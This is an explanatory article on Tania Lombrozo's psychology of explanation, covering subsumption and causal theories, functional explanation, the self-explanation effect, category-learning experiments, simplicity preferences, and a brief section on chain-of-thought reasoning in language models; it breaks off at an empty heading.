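# Tania Lombrozo's theory of the structure and function of explanation

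## What Lombrozo says explanations are and what they do

Tania Lombrozo is a psychologist at Princeton University who studies why people look for explanations and how explaining changes what they believe. In much of her work, she starts from philosophers' theories about science and asks whether ordinary people reason as those theories describe.

Social psychologists had long studied how people explain one another's behavior, and philosophers had debated what makes a scientific explanation good, but cognitive psychologists came to the subject late. In *The structure and function of explanations* (2006), Lombrozo reviewed their early experiments and argued from them that people explain a fact by fitting it under a general pattern. In doing so, she argued, they apply their earlier beliefs to the fact and learn which of its features to extend to new cases.

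### Causes and patterns

In philosophy, the explanandum is the fact or event being explained. In 1948 Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim proposed that an explanation is a deductive argument from general laws and particular conditions to the explanandum. Their account had an extraordinary influence on later debate, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, but it soon met objections.

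The best-known counterexample concerns a flagpole. If the pole has height *h* and the sun stands at an angle *θ* above the horizon, the shadow has length *h* / tan *θ*. Anyone who knows the height, the angle and the fact that light travels in straight lines can deduce the length of the shadow, and the deduction seems to explain it. But they could also deduce the height by multiplying the length of the shadow by tan *θ*. That deduction is just as valid and uses the same law, yet nobody thinks that a pole is ten meters tall because of its shadow, so explanation has a direction that deduction alone does not supply.

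Many philosophers instead held that to explain an event is to identify what caused it. Others, among them Michael Friedman and Philip Kitcher, kept Hempel's interest in generality. On their view, an explanation shows that what is being explained is an instance of a general pattern (subsumption), and the best patterns account for many different facts at once (unification). Lombrozo (2012), in *Explanation and Abductive Inference*, illustrates the difference with a disease and a virus. Causal theorists say the virus explains the illness because it produced the illness, while unificationists say it does so because the case falls under the generalization that this virus leads to this disease, which in turn falls under a broader one about viruses and diseases. At the time, she knew of no experiment that had tested the theories against each other using cases where they give different answers.

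Her own position in 2006 combines the two. Explanations typically cite causes, and people use their knowledge of general patterns to judge which causes are probable and which are relevant. In her example, someone explains a forest fire by pointing to lightning. The speaker names a cause and assumes a general pattern, that lightning can start fires under certain conditions. The speaker leaves out nearly everything else about the occasion, such as the oxygen in the air, the sound of the thunder, and the time and day of the strike, 22:04 on a Tuesday.

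People leave thunder out of the explanation because it did not cause the fire, and they leave out the hour and the day because no familiar pattern connects them with fires. But oxygen was a cause, and "fires need oxygen" is a broader regularity than anything about lightning, so a person looking for the widest pattern ought to cite it. A point from Lombrozo's 2012 chapter explains why people don't. Most explanations, she notes, address why one thing happened rather than another. The bank robber Willie Sutton, asked why he robbed banks, supposedly answered, "Because that's where the money is." He explained why he robbed banks rather than other places, when the questioner wanted to know why he robbed at all. Oxygen surrounds both the forest that burned and the forest that did not, so it cannot account for the difference between them.

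Pairing causes with patterns does meet the flagpole objection, but only because it includes causes. The pole and the sunlight produce the shadow, and the shadow does not produce the pole. A pattern alone would fail just as a deduction does, since the regularity that links heights with shadows can be read in either direction. Relying on causes creates a problem in mathematics, where people explain why a theorem holds although nothing causes it to hold. Lombrozo considers such cases the main difficulty for causal theories, and the question of which patterns are explanatory the main difficulty for unification theories. She suggests that a broader kind of one-way dependence might cover both causal and mathematical explanations. The 2006 article leaves open whether any explanation is truly noncausal. Since she claims only that explanations *typically* cite causes, a few exceptions would not refute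 her.

### Bringing old beliefs to new cases

Lombrozo then describes the consequences for three kinds of reasoning: finding causes, extending properties from known things to unknown ones, and learning from texts or examples.

Everyday evidence about causes is limited, and people supplement it with what they already believe about how things work. Lombrozo cites research by Barbara Koslowski in which children and adults learned that cars of a particular color and size got better gas mileage. The evidence favored neither factor, but both groups attributed the difference to size. When the experimenters suggested how color might affect mileage, for instance if it changed the driver's mood, participants took color more seriously as a possible cause. People who have to find the cause of an event also mostly ask about possible mechanisms, and seldom about what else tends to occur alongside it.

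A similar thing happens when people extend a property from one thing to another. Without relevant knowledge, they go by similarity. Novices who are told that herring and tuna have a disease think wolffish are more likely than dolphins to have it. Fishing experts can infer that tuna might catch the disease by eating infected herring, so they extend it to dolphins, which also eat herring. Explanations can also override people's usual preference for varied evidence. Sparrows and seeds are a more diverse pair than sparrows and dogs, yet most people think a property shared by sparrows and seeds is weaker evidence that living things in general have it. Sparrows eat seeds, which would explain why they share the property.

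The fishing study compares people who differ in many ways besides the explanations they can produce. Bob Rehder, a psychologist at New York University, avoided this problem by inventing the categories. His participants learned, for example, which features most "Kehoe ants" have, such as blood high in iron sulfate. They then saw one ant with a new property and judged how likely a second ant was to share it. Some properties came with no explanation, and others came with one, such as that the ant's venom stings because of the iron sulfate. For unexplained properties, the 24 participants gave ratings about 34 points higher, on a 100-point scale, when the two ants shared three of four features than when they shared one. For explained properties, the gap shrank to about 6 points, and the ratings depended on whether the second ant had the feature named in the explanation.

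In a companion experiment on how typical the first ant was of its kind, however, half of the 30 participants ignored the explanations and kept judging by typicality. Rehder also put each explanation on the screen beside the question, where it was hard to miss, whereas outside the laboratory people have to think of explanations themselves.

The third kind of reasoning brings in the self-explanation effect: people who explain material to themselves learn it better than people who think aloud, read it twice or merely hear whether their answers were right. The gain is largest and most reliable for transfer, that is, for problems unlike those they studied. Third- and fifth-graders who practiced sums such as 7 + 3 + 4 = 7 + __ did better on new problems with subtraction if they also received prompts to explain the practice material to themselves. Lombrozo accounts for this through subsumption.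 A student who explains why a method solves a physics problem has to relate the problem to a principle, and may notice that the method works because of the relation between the forces and not because the problem happens to involve a ramp. The student then knows what a new problem must have in common with the old one. (Her later experiments with invented categories of robots put this idea to a direct test.)

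One study she describes shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of explaining. Jennifer Amsterlaw and Henry Wellman worked with children, mostly three years old, who did not yet understand that a person can act on a false belief. The children predicted where a bear would look for an object that someone had moved while the bear slept. One group worked through 24 such problems over 12 sessions and explained the correct answer each time. A comparison group worked through 24 problems in fewer sessions and explained the correct answer for only half of them. The first group improved more, and only that group succeeded on a new type of problem. Lombrozo credits the frequent explaining, since both groups received the same amount of correction. But the first group's practice was also spread over more sessions, and spacing by itself often helps learning.

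### Does the explaining matter, or only the causal knowledge?

Explanations carry causal knowledge, so a skeptic could attribute all these effects to that knowledge rather than to explaining. Rehder's experiment cannot rule this out, because the explanations he used were statements of cause. Lombrozo offers three reasons, some better than others, for thinking that explanation itself has effects.

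The best evidence comes from experiments in which people explain something that may not be true. Participants who explain why a psychiatric patient might commit suicide, or why people who take risks might make better firefighters, afterwards think the claim more probable. The effect weakens if they then explain the opposite. Participants receive no new causal information. They already had the relevant beliefs and apparently did not use them until they had to explain. But vividly imagining that the claim is true might have the same effect, in which case explaining would be just one of several ways to call up what one knows.

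Lombrozo also points out that people judge claims by qualities such as simplicity and generality, which in her view belong to explanations and not to causal statements. For example, people give a higher probability to explanations with fewer causes. This supports her distinction less than it seems to, because a causal hypothesis can also posit one cause or three, and someone who was only estimating probabilities would often have reason to prefer the hypothesis with one.

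Her remaining reason comes from the theory itself, in which explaining must filter the causal beliefs people use because they explain by calling on general patterns. This prediction is useful, but it cannot count as evidence that the filtering takes place.

This filtering helps people narrow down the possibilities when their beliefs are true, but Lombrozo warns that explaining from false beliefs can perpetuate the error. She adds that explaining generally preserves existing beliefs, and lists as an open question how it could ever lead people to give one up. Part of an answer lies in what they are explaining. The children in the bear study explained the *correct* answer after they had seen it. In research by Robert Siegler that Lombrozo reports in the 2012 chapter, children who explained the right answer to a problem about number improved more than children who explained their own answer,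 which might be wrong.

### Explanations by function

Some explanations seem to put the effect before the cause. People say that tigers have stripes for camouflage, although the camouflage results from the stripes. The philosopher Larry Wright argued in 1976 that such explanations are causal. On his account, a function explains a feature only if the feature is there because it has that result. Tigers have stripes now because earlier tigers with stripes hid better.

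In *Functional explanation and the function of explanation* (2006), Lombrozo and the Harvard developmental psychologist Susan Carey tested whether people reason as Wright says they should. In one story, a woman named Sally owns a park where tourists picnic in caves, and they prefer large caves because these echo. The story had three versions. In the first, Sally enlarges the caves to produce louder echoes. In the second, she notices that visitors like large caves and enlarges the rest without knowing why visitors prefer them. In the third, she enlarges them by accident while making them safer. The 36 participants, most of them Harvard students, then judged several answers to the question of why Sally's caves are large, including the functional answer, "Because larger caves produce audible echoes." Across stories like this, 86% accepted the functional answer when the function was intended,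 50% when it mattered but was not intended, and 17% when the change was an accident. The results did not differ significantly between stories about caves, cats' ears and satellite dishes.

The low figure for accidents supports Wright, but the 50% figure does not. The echoes helped to bring about the larger caves in that version, so by his rule the answer should be acceptable. Half of the participants may have missed the causal link, but a second experiment made that unlikely. In 81% of cases, participants agreed that the maker would probably not have chosen the feature if it had lacked the useful effect, yet they accepted the functional explanation in only 53% of cases.

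The remaining possibilities were that people might require an intention or might want the process to follow a familiar pattern, as deliberate design does and Sally's lucky guess does not. Natural selection can distinguish between these because it is a familiar process that involves no intention. Participants read that a species of lemur had large eyes either because large-eyed lemurs had caught more insects and left more offspring, or because anthropologists had bred them that way. They accepted "because large eyes are better for catching bugs" 94% of the time for natural selection and 78% for breeding, a difference that was not statistically significant.

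Lombrozo and Carey then made an odd process look general by having some participants read two similar episodes before the main story. In that story, a man engineers weed-eating gophers with whatever features sell best, without knowing why they sell. Acceptance of the functional explanation was 58% among participants who read only the main story and 81% among those who read the similar episodes first. Acceptance of the mechanical explanation, that he had modified the gophers' genes, also rose, from 75% to 97%, so part of the increase may reflect a greater readiness to accept any reasonable answer. One result counts against this interpretation: reading three accident stories in a row did not increase acceptance of the functional explanation.

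*Teleology Beyond Explanation*, a later paper, interprets the results differently, citing the cave stories as a sign that functional explanations work best for things that someone designed for a purpose. That fits the first experiment fairly well, but the lemur results count against it. *Structure-function fit underlies the evaluation of teleological explanations* (2018), which reports five studies with 843 participants, suggests instead that people may judge such explanations largely by how well a feature's form suits its function, and pay less attention to mechanism once they know the function. If so, they may often accept a functional explanation because the fit looks good, without considering the causal history that Wright's rule requires.

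Lombrozo and Carey used their results to propose a broader hypothesis, Explanation for Export, which holds that explanations serve to provide information that helps people predict and intervene in other situations. Intervention requires knowing causes, which is why a function must have played a causal role. Prediction requires causes that recur and make a difference when they do, which is why the process must be general. The hypothesis also accounts for why people explain a forest fire by citing an unattended campfire rather than oxygen, since only some forests have an unattended campfire. It also covers a variant of the flagpole example. If a builder chose a pole's height so that its shadow would reach the marks of a sundial, the shadow helps explain the height, because the builder's wish for that shadow guided the construction.

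The hypothesis came after the data, and the paper proposing it describes the two conditions behind it as somewhat post hoc. *A functional approach to explanation-seeking curiosity* later tested what makes people want to know why, in three studies with 867 participants. The strongest predictors were people's expectations that they would learn something and that it would be useful later. This fits the idea that explanation is for export, but it concerns why people look for explanations, not how useful the explanations turn out to be. In *The Instrumental Value of Explanations* (2011), Lombrozo adds that people need not have any such use in mind, and that an explanation can feel like an end in itself even if its value lies in later prediction and control.

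### Learning without new observations

A student who explains a textbook to herself receives no facts beyond those on the page, and someone who explains from memory receives none at all, so it is not obvious how either could learn anything. Lombrozo addresses this puzzle for explanation, mental simulation, analogy and reasoning in *Learning by thinking in natural and artificial minds* (2024).

Lombrozo holds that the mind already contains the basis of the new knowledge, but not in a form that the person can use. In her simplest example, someone knows that today is Wednesday and that she should avoid a certain parking lot on Wednesdays, but does not realize that she should avoid it today. Once she puts the two facts together, she can act on the result. Form matters even when the information stays the same. For example, 48 is easier to recognize as an even number than XLVIII.

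Explaining is less transparent than deduction because it has no obvious premises. Lombrozo proposes that people's explanatory preferences play the role of premises. For example, people tend to favor explanations with fewer unexplained causes. When they choose such an explanation, they reach the same conclusion as if they had reasoned from the premise that these explanations are more probable, though they need not be aware of that premise or able to state it. Explaining can also expose gaps in people's understanding. People overestimate how well they understand a zipper or a microwave oven until they try to explain how it works.

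She finds the same kind of learning in computers. When asked whether 420 is 60% of 700, the language model GPT-4 answered no. While explaining its answer, it calculated that 0.60 × 700 is 420 and corrected itself without outside feedback.

People lack the time and memory to draw every conclusion as soon as they have the premises, and they do not know in advance which conclusions they will need, so it makes sense for them to work things out "on demand." Their conclusions may still be false, since, as Lombrozo points out, even a valid deduction can have a false conclusion if its premises are false. She argues that evolution and experience have shaped how people think, so she expects the results to be at least somewhat reliable, but she lists the conditions under which such thinking misleads as an open question. She also notes that even a false explanation sometimes leaves the learner better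 off, because the attempt to explain revealed a conflict between two beliefs.

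## Why explaining helps people learn: the rival accounts and the tests

Prompts to explain help people learn from ordinary course material as well as from laboratory puzzles. In *Inducing Self-Explanation* (2018), Kiran Bisra and colleagues combined 69 comparisons of learners with and without such prompts and found an average advantage of 0.55 standard deviations for those who received them. If scores follow a bell curve, the average student with prompts does better than about 71% of students without them. This average doesn't show why the prompts work, and psychologists have proposed several reasons.

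### Four accounts

The simplest account is that explaining takes effort. Someone who has to say why an answer is right must attend to the material more closely than someone who only reads it, and may also become more interested in it. If this account is complete, any equally demanding activity should help as much, and people who explain should learn more of everything, including details.

According to another account, explaining helps because people are poor judges of what they understand, and trying to explain something exposes the gaps and errors. When an explanation breaks down at a particular point, the learner can see what to reread or which belief to revise. If this account is right, explaining should help most when a learner's understanding has gaps or errors, and pointing these out directly should work about as well.

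Explaining may also tie new material to what the learner already believes, making it easier to remember and use. If so, explaining should help less when the material is wholly unfamiliar, because the learner has no relevant beliefs to connect it to.

Joseph Jay Williams, then a psychologist at Berkeley, proposed the subsumptive constraints account with Lombrozo in 2010. On this account, explaining a fact means fitting it under a general pattern, and broader patterns explain better. People who try to explain something therefore have to look for a pattern, and they have a reason to keep looking if the one they find covers only some of the cases. A learner who finds a broad pattern can apply it to new problems, which would explain why the self-explanation effect is largest for transfer. The account also makes two riskier predictions. Explaining should help people learn patterns but not details,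 and it should hinder learning when the patterns are misleading.

These accounts are mostly compatible. A learner might notice a gap because no known pattern covers the case, draw on earlier beliefs to find one that does, and concentrate harder throughout. Williams and Lombrozo expect explaining to work in several ways. They disagree only with the view that a general boost to learning is enough to account for the benefit, so the useful experiments are those in which explaining should help with one kind of learning but not another.

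### Eight robots

Williams and Lombrozo (2010), in *The Role of Explanation in Discovery and Generalization*, showed adults pictures of eight alien robots, four called glorps and four called drents. Three of the four glorps had square bodies and three of the four drents had round ones, so body shape was an easy rule to spot but sorted only 75% of the robots correctly. A subtler rule, based on the feet, sorted all eight. Each robot's feet had a different shape, but all the glorps' feet were pointy and all the drents' were flat. Color was unrelated to category.

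The experimenters invented glorps so that people would have few beliefs about them. Neither links to prior knowledge nor the correction of old misconceptions obviously accounts for why explainers prefer the feet to the bodies.

In Experiment 1, 150 people saw each robot for 50 seconds. Half typed an explanation of why it might be a glorp or a drent, and the other half typed a description of it. Afterwards, 26 of the 75 explainers could state the foot rule, compared with 6 of the 75 describers. Explainers also did better at sorting new robots with unfamiliar feet, so they had learned about pointiness in general and not just a list of shapes. Describers remembered details better, at least for the six robots that fit the body rule, which they told apart from similar new ones more accurately.

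Describing takes as much time and typing as explaining and demands close attention to the robots, so this comparison tests whether attention is enough, which it evidently isn't. The describers mentioned feet more often than the explainers did, but they tended to name the particular shape, such as a triangle, while explainers more often used general words like "pointy." The explainers also didn't do better simply because the question told them there was a rule to find, since 46 describers and 40 explainers found one of the two rules, but most of the successful describers settled for the one about body shape.

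Describing might still have held people back by focusing them on details. In Experiment 2, the comparison group therefore said aloud whatever came to mind, which tests whether the benefit comes from putting thoughts into words. All 240 participants knew beforehand that they would have to sort robots later. Of the 120 who explained, 48 found the foot rule, compared with 16 of the 120 who thought aloud.

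This experiment also bears on the idea that explaining works by exposing gaps. Half of each group spent the main study period on the two robots that broke the body rule, and the other half on two that followed it. Among people who thought aloud, 8 of 60 reported the foot rule in each half. Among explainers, 26 reported it after studying the exceptions and 22 after studying the robots that followed the rule, and only some of the other measures showed a reliable advantage for explaining the exceptions. Because of an error in running the experiment, only 103 participants gave usable answers about whether they had noticed the exceptions. In that group, about two thirds of those who thought aloud had noticed them. They knew that the body rule failed for some robots but mostly did nothing about it. A defender of the gap account could reply that explaining makes people treat an exception as a gap.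 That is plausible, but it assumes that a good explanation should cover every case, which is the central idea of the subsumptive constraints account.

Both comparison tasks might have interfered with learning, so Experiment 3 compared explaining with free study. The 120 students had two minutes with all eight robots, and half were asked to explain while the rest studied however they liked. Seventeen of the 60 explainers found the foot rule, compared with 8 of the 60 free studiers. This difference may understate the effect of explaining, since 23 of the free studiers reported that they had been trying to explain anyway. The two groups gave similar estimates of the chance that a single feature separated all the robots (38% and 42% on average), which is further evidence that the prompt to explain did more than hint that such a feature existed.

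In all three experiments, most explainers still missed the foot rule. Another objection would remain even with more comparison groups. Asking why a robot is a glorp is close to asking what makes something a glorp, so people may have looked for a rule without exceptions because the question seemed to require one. Williams and Lombrozo answer that it isn't clear that this competes with their account, since a defining feature is one kind of general pattern. But that still leaves open whether explaining leads people to look for patterns when the question doesn't prompt them to, or when looking for one is a bad idea.

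### When the pattern has exceptions

In *The Hazards of Explanation*, Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder (2013) built a task in which looking for a pattern was a bad idea. Their 240 participants learned to sort ten vehicles into two categories, "Dax" and "Kez." Each description listed a unique color, a feature suited to a cold or a hot climate (such as driving on glaciers or being used on safaris), and three irrelevant features. Participants could memorize the ten colors or notice that Daxes suited cold climates and Kezes suited hot ones.

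For half of the participants, the climate pattern held for all ten vehicles. For the others, it failed for two of the ten, and the exceptions changed from one round to the next, so color was the only reliable guide. After each guess, participants saw the right answer and either explained it aloud or thought aloud. They continued until they had sorted all ten vehicles correctly or completed 15 rounds.

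When the pattern was misleading, 52% of the explainers never reached perfect classification, compared with 25% of those who thought aloud. When it was reliable, explainers learned slightly faster, but the difference was not statistically significant. When participants later sorted single features, the explainers made fewer mistakes on the climate features and more on the colors, whether or not the pattern had been reliable.

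If explaining only boosted attention in general, people who explained should have learned the colors sooner, or at least no later, because the colors were on the screen in every round and never misled anyone. Extra effort alone cannot make people learn more about one item on a short list and less about another. Effort directed at patterns could, but nothing in the instructions directed it there. The prompt asked about one vehicle at a time, which if anything should have drawn attention to details peculiar to that vehicle. Attention may well be part of how explaining works, but a theory also has to account for where the attention goes.

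The result also better addresses the worry about the question's wording, because explainers kept trying to use a pattern that repeatedly led them to wrong answers. A second experiment replaced the vehicles with people. Participants learned which of ten individuals often gave to charity, using names and photographs or less specific clues about age and personality. The comparison group expected to explain each person's behavior later, so both groups had the same reason to think that an explanation existed. When the age and personality patterns had exceptions, explainers made more errors, and they still made more errors on the exceptions in the fifth and last round. When the patterns were perfect, however, explaining brought no detectable benefit. The two experiments therefore provide much stronger evidence that explaining can impair learning than that it can help.

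Williams and colleagues point to similar trade-offs in earlier research. People who explained the solutions to riddles did better on analogous riddles than people who memorized them, but remembered the originals less well. Students who explained causal claims later defended such claims by citing possible mechanisms and overlooked relevant evidence about which things occur together. In another study, a prompt about concepts improved students' grasp of the concepts but worsened their grasp of procedures. In each case, though, the prompt may simply have directed people's attention to certain material. The vehicle experiment is more convincing because its prompt did not direct attention in this way.

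### What prior beliefs contribute

The robots used in the 2010 research had meaningless names, which limited the influence of prior knowledge. In *Explanation and prior knowledge interact to guide learning*, Williams and Lombrozo (2013) tested what happens when names can draw on that knowledge. They showed 407 students eight robots that could be sorted perfectly by either of two rules, the shape of the feet or which antenna was shorter. Some students saw the names "Glorp" and "Drent," and others saw "Outdoor" and "Indoor." The latter names make the feet seem relevant, because pointy or flat feet might suit different kinds of ground.

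Students who explained and had the meaningful names were the most likely to discover the foot rule. With the meaningless names, explaining instead made students more likely to discover the antenna rule. The meaningful names did not significantly help students who studied freely find the foot rule, so knowledge available to everyone affected discovery mainly among those who explained.

Most students who explained found exactly one rule, while most of those who studied freely found none, but the two groups were about equally likely to find both. Among students who had found one rule, those who explained were less likely to have found the other. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that explaining gives learning a general boost, and it suggests that people who explain stop looking once they have a pattern that satisfies them.

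Williams and Lombrozo conclude that explainers use prior beliefs to judge how widely a pattern will hold, including in cases they have not seen. If so, the idea that explaining connects new material to prior beliefs is compatible with their account, because the connection helps people choose between patterns. In line with this, prior knowledge had a weaker effect on explainers who believed it was irrelevant to how the categories extended to new robots.

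Young children behave similarly, but their results also expose a weakness in the theory. In *Explaining Constrains Causal Learning in Childhood*, Walker, Lombrozo and colleagues (2017) showed five-year-olds blocks that did or did not make a machine play music. One color predicted the music for all eight blocks and another for six. Some children had to say why each block worked or failed, and others only reported what had happened. The children who explained were more likely to rely on the color that always worked. In another study, the better predictor was again a color, but the weaker one was the block's size, which fit what children already believed about causes. This time the children who explained were more likely to rely on size, even though it accounted for fewer of the blocks in front of them.

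Walker and colleagues interpret this as a preference for the pattern that covers the most cases, counting past experience as well as present evidence. That may be right, but if explainers in the last study had favored color, the same preference could have accounted for that too, since color covered more of the blocks. Unless researchers can say in advance how much past experience weighs against eight new observations, the theory doesn't make a firm prediction when the two conflict.

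### Comparison and contrast

People may look for a pattern by comparing cases. In *Explanation recruits comparison in a category-learning task*, Edwards, Williams and colleagues (2019) used the glorps and drents again and asked people how much comparing they had done. People told to explain reported more comparing than people told to compare pairs of robots. Comparing all the members of a category worked better than comparing pairs, and it statistically accounted for only part of the advantage of explaining. These were self-reports, though, and people who have just found a rule may remember doing more comparing than they did.

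If comparison accounts for much of the benefit of explaining, teachers might sometimes do better to ask students to compare directly. Edwards and colleagues describe a study in which students learned more about the circulatory system by comparing a flawed model with an expert's model than by explaining the expert's model. In a study of physics problems, however, students who explained worked examples did better on new problems similar to the ones they had studied than students who compared the examples. The two groups did about equally well on less similar problems.

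Seth Chin-Parker and Julie Cantelon raise a different challenge in *Contrastive Constraints Guide Explanation-Based Category Learning* (2017). They argue that the context of a why-question determines what counts as an answer. "Why is this a glorp?" means "Why is this a glorp rather than a drent?", so someone trying to answer looks for what distinguishes glorps from drents. The story about Willie Sutton and the banks illustrates the same point.

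Chin-Parker and Cantelon reproduced the main result of the robot experiments, that explaining helps people find rules, but they dispute that breadth alone guides the search. If every glorp and drent had two arms, that would be the broadest pattern available, but nobody would give it as the reason a robot is a glorp. The subsumptive constraints account needs something like contrast to exclude such patterns. Breadth still matters, though, because body shape also distinguishes most glorps from most drents, and explainers were still more likely than others to look beyond it and find the pattern in the feet. The two ideas are compatible if contrast determines which patterns are relevant and people then prefer the relevant pattern that covers the most cases.

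### Finding a rule or recognizing one

Explaining might lead people to a broad rule by helping them think of it, or by making them value it more once they have. Brockbank and Walker (2022), in *Explanation impacts hypothesis generation, but not evaluation, during learning*, separated these possibilities with a task about fishing lures, each made of one shape above another. Lures with a pointy shape at the bottom caught fish. Participants saw eight lures and whether each one caught fish, and either explained each result or described each lure.

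In the first experiment, with 86 students, 51.2% of the explainers came up with a correct rule, compared with 18.6% of the describers. All the students then rated several rules supplied by the experimenters. Both groups rated the correct rule highly, and whether explainers rated it slightly higher depended on the analysis. A second experiment, with 164 students and a finer scale, found no difference between the groups' ratings of the correct rule, which averaged 81 out of 100 for explainers and 85 for describers.

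The explainers and describers in the first experiment remembered the lures equally well, which is more evidence against a general increase in attention. The explainers also mentioned far fewer features than the describers, so they didn't succeed by considering more of them. But they more often used abstract terms and suggested reasons why a fish might bite.

This finding requires Williams and Lombrozo to describe their theory more narrowly. They write that asking why makes people apply the standards of a good explanation. The describers seem to have had the same standards, since they recognized the best rule as readily as anyone when they saw it, but they had not used them to look for one. The narrower claim is that asking why makes people search for a rule that meets those standards. The vehicle and charity experiments can fit this claim if explainers kept thinking up new patterns after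 old ones failed. Williams and colleagues suspect that participants in the charity task switched between age and personality instead of giving up on patterns.

The evidence stayed on the screen while participants rated the rules, which made judging easy, so the result may not extend to harder judgments. Brockbank and Walker suggest that explaining may affect judgment in those cases, and cite an earlier study with statistics problems in which explaining helped even people who already had the correct procedure.

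### Step-by-step reasoning in language models

Lombrozo and several computer scientists have used cases where thinking makes people perform worse to predict where it will do the same to language models. Chain-of-thought prompting, which tells a model to write out intermediate steps before it answers, usually improves performance, especially in mathematics and logic. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (2025, first released in 2024), Liu, Geng and colleagues chose six tasks that people do worse at when they deliberate or put their thoughts into words, and tested models on them with and without such reasoning.

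In one task, modeled on the work with misleading patterns, the models had to learn labels for a list of items in which a general rule had exceptions. They went through the list repeatedly until they got every label right. GPT-4o needed an average of 2.9 rounds when it answered directly and 12.5 when it reasoned step by step, an increase of 331%. The average rose from 2.3 to 6.4 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 2.4 to 5.5 for Claude 3 Opus.

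Step-by-step reasoning also hurt performance on two other tasks. In one, models saw strings of letters generated by hidden rules and had to decide whether a new string followed the same rules; GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 87.5% to 64.4%. In the other, a face recognition task, all six models did worse. Results on the remaining three tasks were mixed. For instance, people become worse at spotting a contradiction if they first explain how both statements could be true, but reasoning generally helped the models. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the formal logic in the models' training data.

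They suggest that people and language models share some limits because both rely on language, which expresses broad, simple patterns more easily than arbitrary exceptions. The result for exceptions fits the idea that reasoning in words favors general rules. But it supports the subsumptive constraints account only indirectly, because the models had to reason step by step, not explain *why* an item had its label. A human parallel would be thinking aloud, and in the vehicle experiment people did better when they thought aloud.

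The models in the exceptions task date from 2024, several generations ago, but reasoning can still lower some newer models' scores on other tasks. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tested models on simple operations with letters and words, such as recognizing palindromes. With one worked example in the prompt, Qwen3.6-27B scored 0.90 without its reasoning mode and 0.82 with it, while Gemma4-31B did about equally well either way. Those tasks have clear rules and no exceptions, so a preference for broad patterns would not explain the drop. *SyntaxBench* attributes it to the reasoning text making the form of the answers more variable on tasks the model can already do.

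## Whether the explanations people prefer are true or instructive

People who explain things look for broad patterns, sometimes even misleading ones. Lombrozo attributes this to their standards for what makes an explanation good. Philosophers call the features that meet such standards "explanatory virtues", and psychologists have mostly studied two of them, simplicity and breadth.

One view is that these preferences are useful guides to the truth. People rarely know how probable each possible explanation is, and they have little time to find out. In 1965 the philosopher Gilbert Harman described "inference to the best explanation", in which people conclude that a hypothesis is true because it would explain the evidence better than its rivals. If good explanations tend to be true, people who reason this way will often be right without calculating probabilities. Statisticians make a related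 argument for simplicity, that a complicated hypothesis can fit chance patterns in the data and then predict new cases badly.

The opposing view is that these preferences are biases that make weak explanations feel good. In *Explanatory Preferences Shape Learning and Inference* (2016), Lombrozo allows for both possibilities. She uses the term "explanatory vices" for features that raise people's opinion of an explanation when they shouldn't.

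### One disease or two

In an early study, participants read that a woman felt tired, had gained weight and had an upset stomach. They preferred the explanation that she was pregnant to the explanation that she had mononucleosis, had stopped exercising and had a virus. But three such things are seldom true at once, so participants may simply have picked the more probable explanation.

In *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, Lombrozo (2007) separated an explanation's simplicity from its probability by inventing diseases and telling participants how common each one was. An alien called Treda has sore "minttels" and purple spots. Tritchet's syndrome always causes both symptoms, Morad's disease always causes only the soreness, and a Humel infection always causes only the spots. Participants chose the explanation they found most satisfying.

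The simpler explanation can be the less probable one. Suppose that 1 in 100 aliens has Tritchet's syndrome, while 2 in 10 have Morad's disease and 2 in 10 have a Humel infection, independently of each other. Then 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 in 100, have both of the common diseases. Either explanation guarantees both symptoms, so their relative probability depends only on how common they are, and the pair is four times as likely as the single disease.

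In the main experiment, each of 144 students saw one set of frequencies. When the pair was twice as likely as the single disease, 67% still chose the single disease. Most students chose the pair only when it was ten times as likely. Even then, 39% chose the single disease, although each disease in the pair affected more than 80% of the aliens. Lombrozo tested no ratio between three and ten, so the turning point could lie anywhere in that range. From all the choices, she estimated that students treated the simpler explanation as about four times as probable as the frequencies implied. Someone with that bias could not decide between the explanations in the illustration above.

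Poor arithmetic does not explain this bias, since 69% of the students correctly solved a problem that required the same kind of calculation. But the bias mostly disappeared in a later experiment when Lombrozo did the calculation for one group, telling them how many aliens had each pair of diseases. The pair was one and a half times as likely as the single disease, and only 17% of this group chose the single disease, compared with 61% of students who saw the same frequencies without the totals. Asking another group for the most *likely* explanation, without giving the totals, lowered the share only to 46%.

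These results suggest that people judge an explanation by its simplicity instead of working out its probability. That is sensible when they can't work it out, but most of these students could have, and the shortcut led many of them to the wrong answer.

The effect on memory is harder to defend. In another experiment, 108 students watched aliens test positive or negative for each disease and later estimated how common the diseases were. About 7% of the aliens had the disease that caused both symptoms. In the two conditions where a pair of diseases was the more likely explanation, students who chose the pair estimated this figure at 8% and 10% on average, while those who chose the single disease estimated it at 19% and 29%. This second group apparently remembered the evidence as more favorable to their explanation than it had been.

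### Counting unexplained causes

Simplicity can mean several things, and Lombrozo's disease experiments did not show which of them people care about. Pacer and Lombrozo, in *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root* (2017), compared counting all the causes an explanation cites with counting only those it leaves unexplained. Suppose a man is tired and losing weight because he has insomnia and a poor appetite. These two problems may have arisen separately, or depression may have caused both. The explanation that includes depression cites three causes instead of two, but it leaves only one unexplained.

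In an experiment with alien diseases arranged in the same way, 83% of participants chose the explanation with the additional common cause. A comparison group saw a single chain, in which one disease might or might not have caused another. For this group, the longer explanation added a cause without reducing the number of unexplained causes, and 44% chose it. People who wanted as few causes as possible would have chosen the shorter explanation in both cases.

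The experiment had only 36 participants, and they may have assumed that two diseases rarely occur together unless something causes both. A second experiment therefore showed 291 people a sample of 120 aliens. They still chose the common cause more often than the sample warranted, even when three times as many aliens had both diseases without that cause. This preference resembles Friedman's idea of unification, that science advances by reducing the number of things people have to accept as given.

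Another experiment confirmed that explaining can distort memory. Among participants who favored the common cause against the evidence, those who chose their explanation before estimating the frequencies misremembered the sample more than those who estimated first.

Pacer and Lombrozo nevertheless think the preference is useful. Knowing about a cause with several effects helps people predict all of them, and removing it may prevent them all. If that is why people like such causes, they should like them more when the effects follow reliably. In the last experiment, the common cause was always half as frequent as the alternative, but how reliably it produced the two diseases varied. People chose it more often when it was more reliable. This fits the proposal, though people who had not kept count of the aliens may also have assumed that a reliable cause was a probable one.

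The materials were difficult, and comprehension checks excluded around half of the participants in each experiment. The main results held when the researchers relaxed the checks, but the results still come from people who could follow complicated instructions.

### Why simpler explanations seem more probable

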